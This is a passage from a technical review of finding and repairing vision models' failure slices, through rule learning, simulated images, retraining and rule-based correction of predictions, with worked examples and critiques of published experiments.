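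In the first two scenarios the detector did worse on nearby cars, which the group had not expected. The x coordinate in scenario 1 also measures distance, because the camera never moves. A value above −198.1 puts the second car more than about 11 metres away. In scenario 2 the success and failure rules have the same conditions on time and weather, so they differ mainly in distance.

Some of the failure rules are extremely narrow. Only one model in 14 is a Pranger, so the rule for scenario 1 covers at most 7% of scenes and about 18% of the failures. The rule for scenario 3 covers fewer than one scene in 200. The rule for scenario 4 requires three specific models and three colour ranges, which would occur together in about one scene in 180,000. The group reports that its failure rules cover between 69% and 96% of the "feature space", but these figures cannot be the share of scenes that meet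 the rules' conditions.

The scenario 4 rule must capture a real pattern in the failures, since more than half of the 500 new images were incorrect, compared with one in ten before. But it probably describes one training scene in too much detail. The success rule for the same scenario leaves the Patriot out of its list of models, which suggests that the first car's model matters. The failure rule's other conditions might be irrelevant.

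The choice of learner made a large difference to the share of incorrect images:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 34.7% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| Decision tree | 70.3% | 41.8% | 50.6% | 37.5% |
| Anchors | 87.2% | 35.7% | 83.4% | 57.3% |
| Decision tree with neuron activity | 73.0% | 44.9% | 49.4% | 9.9% |
| Anchors with neuron activity | 67.4% | 42.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |

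Anchors found the purest groups of failures in three scenarios, but its rules were narrow. Neuron activity contributed to the best rule for successes in all four scenarios. It was less useful for failures, and two of the failure rules did no better than the original program. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how few incorrect images fitted a common pattern.

### Changing one attribute and holding the rest

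A fixed collection of photographs shows which attributes occur together with failures. With a generator, developers can also change one attribute while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the failure goes away. In the earlier example of photographs that were often both dark and blurred, they could render each night scene twice, once sharp and once blurred.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along a runway. The aircraft reached the centre line within ten seconds and stayed near it in only 55% of about 4,000 simulated runs. It did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although the runway was bright and easy to see. The group noticed that the aircraft's shadow crossed the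 image in the afternoon.

Clouds remove the shadow but also dim the light, so photographs could not easily have shown whether the shadow was responsible. In the simulator, the group kept the sky clear, varied only the time of day, and ran the test with shadows on and then off. Without shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The group also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. All of them succeeded, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering.

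The 2018 *Scenic* study starts from one image in which SqueezeDet drew three boxes around a single car. Fremont, Yue and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of this scene fixed and rendered 150 images from each. When they varied the car's model and colour, precision rose from 33% to 80%, which means the number of boxes per car fell from three to about 1.2. When they varied only the background, precision rose to 51%, or about two boxes per car. Results from further programs suggested that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera contributed to the error, which is consistent with the rules that Kim and colleagues later learned.

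Changing one attribute within the same scene would also make the earlier test of "north" in the Vienna rules more sensitive. Suppose developers render 100 scenes with a utility bike facing north, then turn only the bike to face east and render them again. The detector misses the bike in both versions of 25 scenes, in only the north version of another 25, and in only the east version of 5. Scenes with the same result in both versions provide no evidence that direction matters, so the test compares the 25 with the 5. The difference is (25 − 5) / √30, or about 3.7 standard errors. It was about three in the earlier test, which had the same miss rates but used separate sets of scenes.

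Such tests can miss failures that occur only when two attributes combine, and some attributes cannot change separately, such as position and distance when the camera is fixed. The generator may also change more than developers intend. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, varies several attributes according to a plan and calculates how strongly the model's errors depend on each. In one experiment, the generator also altered an object's size when it changed the drawing style. The measured effect of style tripled and that of size fell by two thirds, so developers would have blamed the wrong attribute. Sarkar warns that diffusion models, which generate images from text or other guidance, separate attributes less cleanly than programs that render scenes.

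### Rendered and real images

A detector may fail on rendered images for reasons that do not exist in real ones, or the reverse. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences between rendered and real images in object appearance, environment, camera, background and scene composition. Kim and colleagues trained and tested their detector on images from the same game, so these differences do not distort their results, but the results also provide no evidence about real roads.

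Grand Theft Auto V sometimes added pedestrians that the program had not specified, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The recorded features did not include pedestrians, so no rule could refer to them. The group thinks this may be why anchors did poorly in scenario 2.

Rendered images seem better for comparing models than for studying how one model fails. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compares four models on real and synthetic images of road debris. The same model came first on both sets, even in 10,000 random resamples of each. But all four produced more false positives on the synthetic images, and their patterns of failure, which slice discovery depends on, differed from those on real images.

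A model can also produce the same output on a real image and its synthetic copy for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested this with matched pairs of driving images, ten image generators and three vision systems. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the system's output and mapped which pixels had to change. They compared these maps between the real and synthetic versions. Visual similarity and output similarity were at best weak predictors of how similar the maps were. Matching failure rates on real and rendered images are therefore not enough to show that the failures have the same cause.

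The direct check is to find real images that meet the rule and run the detector on them. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses a scenario program as a search query that returns the labelled scenes the program could have produced. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video. On 20 real driving videos, it gave the right answer for 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, both now old models. Wrong labels caused its mistakes, so this check depends on accurate facts too. The researchers tested only the search, not whether any simulated failure recurred in the videos.

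### Editing photographs

Image models can stay closer to real data by changing part of a photograph and leaving the rest. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first finds rare attribute values on which the classifier has low accuracy. It then edits training photographs to have those values, using a diffusion model that follows the outlines of the original. A vision-language model checks that each edited image has the new attribute and still fits its label, and *SafeFix* retrains the classifier on the images that pass.

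In a test with ten classes of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% on objects with a fabric texture. Accuracy on objects against rocks, which the group had not targeted, stayed the same. The gains are based on few images. The percentages are consistent with the classifier getting five more right out of 103 pink objects and four more right out of as few as 41 fabric ones. The group also measured the gains on the same validation images it had used to find the weak attributes.

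Edited photographs can still look artificial. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) replaced real objects on roads with generated ones, and open-vocabulary detectors scored lower. The paper notes that a lack of photorealism could explain the drop, in which case it would reveal little about the objects.

### How closely new images should follow a rule

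A rule that isolates failures well may still be too narrow for producing training data. After tracing the extra boxes to cars close to the camera, Fremont, Yue and colleagues replaced 10% of the detector's training images with images of close cars. Precision rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell slightly, from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they also required a shallow viewing angle, precision rose only to 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failing image instead lowered precision to 78.7%.

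Adding only images of the failure case also made TaxiNet worse. The network did badly where another runway crossed the aircraft's own. After a first round of retraining on varied images, the aircraft met the requirement in 82% of runs. The group then enlarged the training set by 20% and trained the network further. Success rose to 85% when the added images were varied, but fell to 73% when they all showed the crossing. It reached 86% when the group instead built a new training set that showed the crossing more often but still included the rest of the runway.

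Sarkar's results suggest that broad coverage can be better than targeting. He trained a classifier on simple shapes in only five of 40 orientations, with each shape's horizontal position revealing its class. Images targeting these two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but the same number of images drawn at random from all combinations raised it to 82.4%. Random images work well when the generator has few attributes and every value is common, but they would contain almost no examples of a slice that occurs once in thousands of scenes.

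Developers should therefore test a rule like the one for scenario 4 before generating training data from it, by removing one condition at a time and rendering new images. If the failure rate stays high without a condition, they can leave that condition out so that the training data covers more of the classifier's failures.

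## Retraining on data that match the rules

Once a rule has passed its checks, developers can repair the classifier by training it further on inputs that match the rule. Collevati and colleagues call this "model mending". Not every slice discovery method includes repair; *CB-SLICE*, for example, leaves the link from discovery to repair for future work.

### Turning a rule into training data

A rule such as "utility bike, north" specifies only a vehicle's type and direction. Everything else in the new images should vary, including colours, sizes and the other vehicles in the scene. If all the new utility bikes were red, the network might learn to label red bikes "urban bicycle". When a class has several rules, the new images should cover all of them. The Vienna group's new images for "urban bicycle" therefore showed utility bikes facing north or south.

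Developers must also decide how general a rule to act on. The TaxiNet retraining showed the danger of adding only one narrow kind of image. The Vienna group nevertheless used the most specific candidate that passed its one-third threshold. The group had made dirt bikes scarce regardless of which direction they faced, but the images it added showed dirt bikes facing north.

A generator can produce as many matching images as developers need. Without a generator, they can search a larger collection, as the group did for ImageNet, but that collection may contain only a few matches.

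Reweighting needs no new images. Training normally minimises the average loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. Developers can instead give images in the slice a larger weight:

weighted loss = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and wᵢ is its weight. *No Subclass Left Behind* uses a stricter version, which trains the network to improve on whichever group it currently does worst on. Both methods reuse the same examples. The Super-CLEVR training set had about 22 utility bikes and about 2,800 vehicles of each common type, so each utility bike would need a weight of about 125 to give utility bikes as much influence as a common type. The network could then memorise those 22 bikes without getting better at recognising others. Reweighting is more promising for a slice that already has hundreds of varied examples.

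### How much to add and how long to train

For ImageNet, the group brought every type up to 500 photographs by adding 473 each of tandem bicycles, mopeds and station wagons, and 447 of jeeps. For Super-CLEVR, the group added 500 scenes per slice. This raised the number of utility bikes from about 22 to at least 520, still less than a fifth of the number for a common type.

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the network's weights. In the simplest form of training,

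new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A high rate lets the network learn the new images quickly but can overwrite what it learned before. A very low rate preserves the old behaviour, including the failure.

The learning rate usually falls during training, and for the Super-CLEVR detectors it fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. For the first repair, the group started again at 0.01, a hundred times the final rate of the original training. For a second repair, they started at 0.001 to avoid harming performance on classes the detectors already handled well.

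The group retrained each Super-CLEVR detector for 20, 40 and 80 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the best result. With nine classes, the enlarged training set had 12,000 images, which the network processed in batches of 16. Twenty epochs therefore took 15,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the original training.

### Damage to other classes

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a neural network's tendency to lose what it has learned, quickly and drastically, when it learns something new. It happens because the same weights serve every class. If all the training images show utility bikes, training improves the network's recognition of them but doesn't correct any harm this does to its recognition of buses.

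The simplest protection is to keep the original images in the training set, so that the network keeps training on every class. The Vienna group did this in the published experiments. Lower learning rates and shorter retraining also help.

A repair can also move errors from one class to a similar one without any forgetting. If the network becomes more likely to label a bicycle "urban bicycle", it will label more utility bikes correctly but may mislabel more mountain bikes. Developers should therefore compare precision and recall for every class before and after the repair, and check similar classes separately. One of the journal's reviewers asked for precision for this reason. Collevati and colleagues replied that recall on the weak classes was the most direct measure of the repair. They also added an appendix with F1 scores, which had improved too.

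### The Super-CLEVR repairs

The table shows the first round of repair. The last two columns are estimates that again assume the scarce type accounts for every miss in its class.

| Detector | Class | Recall before | Recall after | Scarce type | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five classes | motorcycle | 94% | 99% | dirt bike | 76% | 96% |
| Nine classes | urban bicycle | 80% | 94% | utility bike | 60% | 88% |
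| Nine classes | sports motorcycle | 86% | 96% | dirt bike | 72% | 92% |
| Nine classes | specialized bus | 91% | 96% | articulated bus | 82% | 92% |
| Nine classes | offroad car | 92% | 98% | pickup truck | 84% | 96% |
| Five by purpose | high-speed vehicle | 92% | 96% | private jet | 68% | 84% |
| Five by purpose | specialized vehicle | 95% | 98% | articulated bus | 85% | 94% |
| Five by purpose | urban vehicle | 95% | 97% | utility bike | 65% | 79% |
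| Five by purpose | offroad vehicle | 95% | 97% | pickup truck | 80% | 88% |

Retraining for 20 epochs gave the best result for the first two detectors, and 40 epochs for the third. Retraining did little harm to recall on the strong classes. In the nine-class detector, recall fell from 100% to 99% for "sports bicycle", "urban motorcycle" and "urban car", and rose from 99% to 100% for "regular bus". The other two detectors kept 100% recall on all their strong classes.

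Only "urban bicycle" was still below the group's 95% threshold, so the group repeated the whole loop for that class. The three ILP systems returned 52 rules, of which 46 named utility bikes and 44 also specified north, though FOLD-R++ alone produced 46 of the 52. The group added 500 scenes with north-facing utility bikes and trained for another 20 epochs at the lower learning rate. Recall for "urban bicycle" rose to 98%. "Specialized bus" and "urban motorcycle" each gained a point, while "offroad car" and "sports bicycle" each lost one.

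The "sports bicycle" class includes the mountain bikes that look like utility bikes, so its recall shows whether the repair only moved errors from urban bicycles to sports bicycles. The validation set has about 1,070 bicycles in each class. Over both rounds of retraining, the detector correctly identified about 190 more urban bicycles and about 20 fewer sports bicycles, so new errors on sports bicycles offset only a small part of the improvement.

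The threshold may have stopped the other repairs too early. "Urban vehicle" reached 97%, so the group did not repair it again, but the estimate for utility bikes, one of its seven types, is only 79%. That is lower than the 88% that led to a second round in the nine-class detector. The estimate is less certain after a repair because the few remaining misses may include other types.

### Improvement outside the rule

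The figures also suggest that the repairs helped vehicles that the rules did not cover. The estimates imply that the detector with Super-CLEVR's original classes missed about 24 in every 100 dirt bikes before the repair. If the eight directions are equally common, only 12 or 13 of those 100 bikes face north. So at least 11 of the missed bikes faced another direction, and the rule "dirt bike, north" covered at most slightly more than half of the failures.

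After the repair, the detector missed only about 4 dirt bikes in 100. It must therefore have improved on bikes facing other ways, even though the new images showed bikes facing north. The network may have learned features of dirt bikes visible from several angles, or the further training on the original images may have helped. Either way, the repair is not evidence that "north" belonged in the rule, because images of dirt bikes facing in all directions might have worked as well or better.

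The second round for "urban bicycle" gives some support for the direction condition. The first round added utility bikes facing both north and south, but most of the rules learned afterwards specified north. However, the second round also used a different learning rate and more training, so its success does not show that the bikes in the new images had to face north.

### Twelve images or 500

In an earlier version of the paper, Collevati and colleagues had generated only 12 new images per slice and retrained for 10 epochs. The gains were nearly as large as those from 500:

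- "Motorcycle" rose from 94% to 98%, compared with 99% in the later version.
- "Urban bicycle" and "sports motorcycle" rose by around 11 points, compared with 14 and 10.
- "Specialized bus" and "offroad car" rose by 6 points on average, compared with 5.5.
- "Specialized vehicle" rose from 95% to 98% in both versions.
- "High-speed vehicle" rose from 92% to 98%, compared with only 96% in the later version.
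- "Urban vehicle" and "offroad vehicle" rose by one point, compared with two.

A reviewer wrote that 12 images seemed too few to matter in a training set of 10,000, and that if they were enough, the result deserved more discussion. Collevati and colleagues replied that correcting the imbalance without catastrophic forgetting required more images. They switched to 500 but did not explain why 12 had worked.

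Another dozen examples of a type may greatly help a network that has about 22. Some of the gain may also have come from restarting the training, whatever the new images showed. More training alone had not removed the weaknesses after 320 epochs, but those were single long runs in which the learning rate fell gradually and never rose again. The group did not retrain a detector without new images, so both explanations remain possible.

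### The ImageNet repairs

The group added the 1,866 photographs to the training data and retrained the classifier, which it had already trained for 40 epochs, for either 10 or 20 epochs. Retraining for 10 epochs worked slightly better. The table also includes the second round, which added 500 images of minivans.

| Class | Validation images | Before | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
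| Leisure vehicle | 400 | 62.25% | 90.00% | 90.75% |
| Motorcycle | 400 | 83.50% | 96.00% | 96.00% |
| Offroad vehicle | 600 | 85.00% | 90.50% | 91.33% |
| Passenger car | 400 | 80.75% | 90.25% | 90.75% |
| Van | 400 | 88.00% | 85.75% | 85.50% |
| All | 2,200 | 80.32% | 90.55% | 90.91% |

The first round of retraining corrected the classifications of 225 more photographs than it made wrong. About half of that gain came from "leisure vehicle", the class in which tandem bicycles were scarce.

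After the repair, the classifier labeled nine fewer photographs of vans correctly. Collevati and colleagues think this is probably because it got better at similar vehicles, which would be a shift between similar classes rather than catastrophic forgetting. Before the repair, minivans far outnumbered station wagons and jeeps in the training set, so "van" was usually the right label for a vehicle that could have been any of these. The repair made the numbers equal, which would have weakened the classifier's bias toward "van".

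The drop could also be chance. If 15 vans went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the difference of 9 would be about two standard errors (9 / √21). If the counts were 30 and 21, it would be about 1.3 standard errors. The published accuracies give the net change but not the two counts.

### Why the second ImageNet round is uninformative

After retraining with the 500 extra minivans, accuracy on "van" was 85.50%, which is one fewer correctly classified photograph out of 400. Collevati and colleagues concluded that balancing the data further would probably not fix the remaining errors, which might require changes to the network or to how the data were collected.

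However, to protect the other classes, they had set the initial learning rate to 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is 100,000 times lower than the 0.001 used in the first round. For the second Super-CLEVR round, they had lowered the rate only tenfold.

At such a low learning rate, the network can hardly learn anything. The group trained this classifier with Adam, which typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. If the training set had 6,000 photographs, ten epochs in batches of 16 would take 3,750 steps. Even if every step went in the same direction at the full initial rate, a weight could move by only about 0.00004. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding would cancel each step for any weight larger than 0.25.

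The classifier still labeled eight more photographs correctly overall. This may come from layers that keep running averages of their inputs, because training updates those averages whatever the learning rate is. Those layers would also explain why overall accuracy was exactly the same with 10 and 20 epochs.

The experiment is therefore very weak evidence about whether more minivans could help. The group's conclusion may still be right. Minivans were never scarce, so the classifier probably gets them wrong because they resemble jeeps and station wagons, which is harder to fix with more data. To find out, the group could repeat the round at a rate of 0.0001 and check whether "van" improves without harming "offroad vehicle" and "passenger car".

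### What the gains prove

The repairs show that adding images of a scarce type can substantially raise recall on that type with little harm to other classes. They are much weaker evidence that the logical rules were needed.

In Super-CLEVR, developers could have found all five scarce types by counting the vehicles in the training set, without looking at any errors. A count alone would also have flagged these types for the two control detectors, which needed no repair, but an error table would have let developers correct that. On ImageNet, the repair undid the change that had caused the failure by bringing the scarce types back to the same number as the rest. Any method that identified the same types would have led to the same new training set.

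The lack of a held-out test set is a smaller problem. The group chose the best checkpoint and the number of retraining epochs on the same images it used to measure the repair. This favours choices that happen to suit those images, so the reported figures are probably slightly too high. On ImageNet, results for the two retraining lengths differed by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that the effect is small compared with an overall gain of ten points. It matters more for gains of two points, such as those for "urban vehicle" and "offroad vehicle". The new training images were not copies of the validation images, so memorisation cannot explain the improvement.

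Collevati and colleagues also did not retrain a detector on an equal number of randomly chosen images or run another slice discovery method for comparison. A reviewer had suggested comparing the repair with a simple baseline from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that seem most useful to train on, but they compared only technical characteristics. They objected that other systems produce no symbolic rules. The repairs could still be compared, because every method ends with a retrained detector whose recall can be measured.

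The same reviewer asked how much the repair depended on the choice of rules. The group replied that it had pooled the rules, and left a full analysis for future work. Pooling does not show that the chosen rule repairs the detector better than a broader or narrower one would.

Morra, who reviewed the revised version, asked whether people had to analyse and combine the learned rules by hand. If they did, the repairs partly reflect human judgement. The researchers had planted the failures themselves and knew which types to expect, which could have influenced how they simplified the rules.

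### An experiment that would isolate the value of the rules

A controlled experiment would retrain copies of the same defective detector with different new images and keep everything else equal, including the number of new images, the learning rate and the number of training steps. These are the most useful versions for the nine-class detector:

| New training images | What a comparison with the rule-matched images would test |
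|---|---|
| Images that match the learned rules | – |
| None, but the same number of training steps | whether further training is enough |
| Random scenes with the original imbalance | whether more data of any kind is enough |
| Random scenes with all 21 types equally common | whether balanced data work without any search for slices |
| The worst types in an error table, facing any direction | whether the extra conditions in the rules help |
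| The same types, facing directions that the rules exclude | whether the particular direction matters |
| Scenes that another slice discovery method selects from a large random pool | whether rules work better than other ways to find slices |

The balanced random scenes would be a strong baseline. The group added 2,000 scenes, containing about 9,000 vehicles, to this detector's training set. If all types were equally common, about 430 of the vehicles would be utility bikes, nearly as many as the 500 scenes the group generated for that slice. There would also be about 430 of each of the other scarce types. With the original imbalance, the scenes would contain only four or five utility bikes. Experimenters therefore have to define "randomly chosen" before they start.

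The final test should use new images and report recall on each scarce type, separately for vehicles that meet the rule's conditions and those that do not, along with precision and recall for every other class. If the test set has 1,000 new utility bikes, the difference between 88% and 92% recall would be about three standard errors for a given pair of detectors. But two training runs on the same data can give different results, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with at least five separately trained detectors. Training seven versions for 15,000 steps each would take 105,000 steps, roughly as many as training one detector from scratch.

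The number of new images per slice should also vary, for example 12, 50 and 500. If 12 images already give most of the gain, all sensible methods may do equally well with 500, and any advantage of the rules would be visible only with fewer images.

The researchers should also decide in advance how to simplify the rules, or leave the simplifying to people who do not know which failures were planted.

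Finally, the planted slice should be one that simpler methods are likely to miss. The Vienna group's generator can already make a combination of attributes scarce, such as red metal dirt bikes, but the experiments made whole types scarce. A slice defined by three or more attributes would not stand out in a count of types or in an error table of single values and pairs. The researchers would first need to confirm that the detector fails on the slice, because a network that has seen many dirt bikes in other colours may still recognise a red one. If it fails, the experiment would show whether rule learning finds a weakness that the simpler methods miss, and whether retraining on images that match the rule repairs it with less data.

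## Correcting predictions at run time with error rules

Developers can change a classifier's outputs while it is in use instead of retraining it. Since 2023, Paulo Shakarian and colleagues, first at Arizona State University and later at Syracuse University, have developed two kinds of rule for this. An *error detection rule* withdraws a predicted label when certain conditions hold, and a *correction rule* assigns another label in its place.

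### The rules in logic

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, use the example of a model that labels cars with both a make and a country. Suppose it predicts "toyota" and "us" for the same car. If the country is the maker's home country, the labels contradict each other, and these rules could apply:

```
error(X,toyota) :- predicted(X,toyota), predicted(X,us).
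correct(X,dodge) :- predicted(X,toyota), predicted(X,us).
```

The first rule withdraws the label "toyota", and the second assigns "dodge". Detection rules run first, and only an input that has lost a label can receive a new one. If no correction rule applies, the input is left without a label for its make, and a person may have to look at it.

The contradiction does not show which of the two labels is wrong. If the car really is a Toyota and the model got the country wrong, the rule withdraws a correct label. The rule is therefore useful only if "toyota" is wrong often enough in such cases.

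A detection rule can join several conditions with "or", so that any one of them is enough to withdraw the label. Such rules are simpler than those an ILP system can learn, because each condition is true or false of the whole input and the learner only has to choose which conditions to include.

### Where the conditions come from

People design the conditions, and an algorithm chooses among them. Some conditions express knowledge of the subject, such as that the label "walk" is probably wrong if a GPS track is faster than any walk in the training data. Others come from a class hierarchy, as with "toyota" and "us". Conditions can also use other models, such as a second network trained for the same task or a yes-or-no classifier for a single class. For example, a condition can check whether the main model predicts "bus" while the bus classifier outputs "no".

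As with the facts in slice discovery, the choice of conditions limits what the rules can find.

### What withdrawing a label does to precision and recall

Suppose a model labels N inputs "toyota", with precision P and recall R for this class. The rule's coverage s is the share of these predictions that meet its conditions, and its error rate q is the share of the covered predictions that are wrong.

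The model starts with NP correct predictions. The rule withdraws Ns predictions, of which Ns(1 − q) were correct. The new precision is therefore

(NP − Ns(1 − q)) / (N − Ns) = (P − s(1 − q)) / (1 − s)

Subtracting P gives the change:

change in precision = s/(1 − s) × (q − (1 − P))

Precision rises exactly when the rule's error rate is higher than 1 − P, the model's usual error rate for the class. Shakarian and colleagues prove this without assuming that the condition is independent of the model's errors.

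Recall can only fall or stay the same, because a detection rule never adds a label. Since R is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of true Toyotas, there are NP/R true Toyotas. The rule loses Ns(1 − q) of them, so

fall in recall = s(1 − q)R/P

Suppose 800 of 1,000 "toyota" predictions are right, and an error rule covers 100 predictions, of which 70 are wrong. Withdrawing those 100 predictions leaves 770 right out of 900, which raises precision from 80% to 85.6%. If recall was 90%, there are about 889 true Toyotas, and withdrawing the 30 correct predictions lowers recall by 3.4 points, to 86.6%.

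A rule can raise precision and still lower the classifier's F1. F1 rises only if q, the fraction of predictions covered by the rule that are wrong, is greater than 1 − F1/2. In the example, F1 starts at 84.7%, so q has to exceed about 58%. A rule that covered 100 predictions, 40 of them wrong, would raise precision to 82.2% but lower F1 to 82.7%.

The error rate a rule needs also changes with the setting. If the model's precision falls from 80% in clear weather to 50% in fog, a rule with a 40% error rate helps in clear weather but lowers precision in fog, unless its own error rate rises to at least 50%. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition *distribution invariant* if withdrawing labels under it never lowers precision in any of a given set of settings. They suggest contradictory labels as a candidate. In any weather, a contradiction proves that at least one label is wrong, but the rule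 may withdraw a correct one.

### How the learner chooses conditions

The original algorithm comes from *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, by Bowen Xi and three colleagues. Developers set ε, the largest fall in recall they will accept for a class. By the formula above, the rule may then withdraw at most εNP/R correct labels. The algorithm is designed to cover as many wrong labels as possible within that limit.

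This problem has a helpful property. A function f that assigns a value to each set of conditions is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns:

f(A ∪ {c}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {c}) − f(B), whenever A is contained in B

In words, adding condition c to the smaller set A raises the value at least as much as adding it to the larger set B. The number of wrong labels covered is submodular because each label counts only once. If one condition covers 40 wrong labels and another covers 35, 25 of which the first already covers, the second adds only 10.

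Submodular maximisation means searching for the set with the highest value of such a function. Trying every set is impractical, since 200 conditions can form 2²⁰⁰ sets. Xi and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the condition that covers the most additional wrong labels without exceeding the budget. For submodular functions, such algorithms have proven limits on how far their results can fall short of the best set.

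They can still fall short by a lot. With ε at 5%, the budget in the Toyota example is 44 correct labels. Suppose there are three conditions that never overlap:

| Condition | Wrong labels covered | Correct labels covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 |
| B | 45 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 10 |

The greedy algorithm takes A first, and then neither B nor C fits the budget. B and C together would have covered 85 wrong labels and only 20 correct ones.

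The algorithm also keeps adding conditions until no more fit the budget, even if the last ones lower precision. For the rule that covers 70 wrong and 30 correct labels, a further condition that adds one wrong label and 14 correct ones still fits the budget but lowers precision from 85.6% to 85.4%. Developers can prevent this by comparing each added condition's error rate with that of the remaining predictions.

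Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, replaced the objective. They choose the conditions that give the highest F1 for finding errors:

error F1 = 2 × (wrong labels covered) / (all labels covered + all wrong labels)

The numerator and denominator are both submodular. At each step, the algorithm adds the condition that covers the fewest labels per additional error, and it returns the best set it found along the way. In the example, it would take B, then C, then A. Together, these conditions find 135 of the 200 errors but withdraw 60 correct labels, which lowers recall by 6.7 points. This objective suits developers who want to find errors, while the recall limit is safer for those who withdraw labels automatically.

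For correction rules, Xi and colleagues pair each chosen condition with the class whose label it withdraws. For a new label such as "dodge", the algorithm ranks these pairs by the share of the inputs they cover that are actually Dodges. It discards any pair whose share is no higher than the model's existing precision on "dodge", then selects which of the rest to keep.

### Why correcting is harder than detecting

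A theorem by Shakarian and colleagues explains why the algorithm discards those pairs. Let t be the share of the relabelled inputs that belong to the new class. After relabelling, the precision of that class is a weighted average of its old precision and t, so precision falls if t is lower than the old precision.

Suppose that, of the 100 cars labelled both "toyota" and "us", 30 are Toyotas, 45 are Dodges and 25 are Fords. The model also labels 500 other cars "dodge" and gets 400 of them right, so its precision for "dodge" is 80%. Relabelling all 100 cars "dodge" gives 445 correct predictions out of 600, so precision falls to 74.2%.

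The detection rule raises precision only if the error rate among the cars it covers is above 20%. The correction rule raises precision only if more than 80% of the cars it covers belong to one particular class. Correction therefore requires that the old label is usually wrong and that nearly all the errors have the same true label.

Relabelling can improve accuracy even when precision falls. In this example, 45 of the 100 cars have the right make after correction, compared with 30 before. But such gains may be rare if the model is well trained, because it normally predicts the most probable class given what it can detect in the image. If the condition adds no new information, "toyota" may be right only 30% of the time and still be the best available guess.

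With two classes, correction is much easier. If one label is wrong, the other must be right, so t equals q.

### Movement trajectories

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on GeoLife, a collection of GPS tracks, with five classes: walking, cycling, bus, car and train. They split the data so that no journey had parts in both the training and test sets. Earlier studies allowed this overlap, which makes the task too easy. They tried three networks: a CNN (convolutional neural network), the more recent LRCN, then the state of the art, and LRCNa, their version of LRCN with an added attention mechanism. The rules' conditions were yes-or-no classifiers for each class and a check for unusually high speed.

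| Network | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels found | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCNa | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Detection worked far better than correction. The CNN misclassified about a quarter of the tracks, and correction did not raise its accuracy. If the detection figures come from the same test, the rules detected nearly all of these errors, and correcting half of them would have raised accuracy to more than 87%.

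The theorem offers an explanation, since a track that is not a bus ride could belong to any of four other classes. But if yes-or-no classifiers for the five classes reveal almost every error, they should also provide much information about the right class. The published results do not explain why the correction rules could not use that information.

The group also removed walking and driving from the training data to imitate a place with unfamiliar kinds of transport. The rules improved accuracy by 6.4% for LRCNa, 8.5% for LRCN and 7.8% for the CNN. The rules could not assign "walk" or "drive", because the rule learner had seen no examples of either. Xi and colleagues attribute the gain to detection, so their accuracy measure presumably counts "unknown" as right for a track from an unseen class. When the rule learner also received 20% of the samples from the missing classes, accuracy reached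 about 65% for all three networks, an improvement of 17–18%, with no change to the networks themselves.

The recall limit also held at every setting of ε that the group tried with LRCN, and recall often fell by much less than the limit.

### Metal prices

*Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (Lee, Ngu and colleagues, 2024) applied the rules to a two-class problem. Its networks used daily prices from 2020 to 2023 to predict whether the next day's price would be a spike, meaning more than two standard deviations above or below its 20-day average. They were trained on the first 60% of each price series and tested on the rest.

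One network was the base model, and the rules' conditions were based on the outputs of the others. A typical rule changed "no spike" to "spike" if a particular one of the other networks had predicted a spike. Because there are only two classes, withdrawing one label means assigning the other. The group wrote no rules for changing "spike" to "no spike", so recall for spikes could not fall.

These are the results for the base model with the best F1 on each metal:

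| Metal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| Copper | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| Magnesium | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Nickel | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

The cobalt result also illustrates the theorem. Judging from the figures, about 75% of the days the rules relabelled were real spikes. This is slightly below the base model's 82% precision, so precision fell, but recall rose enough to outweigh the loss.

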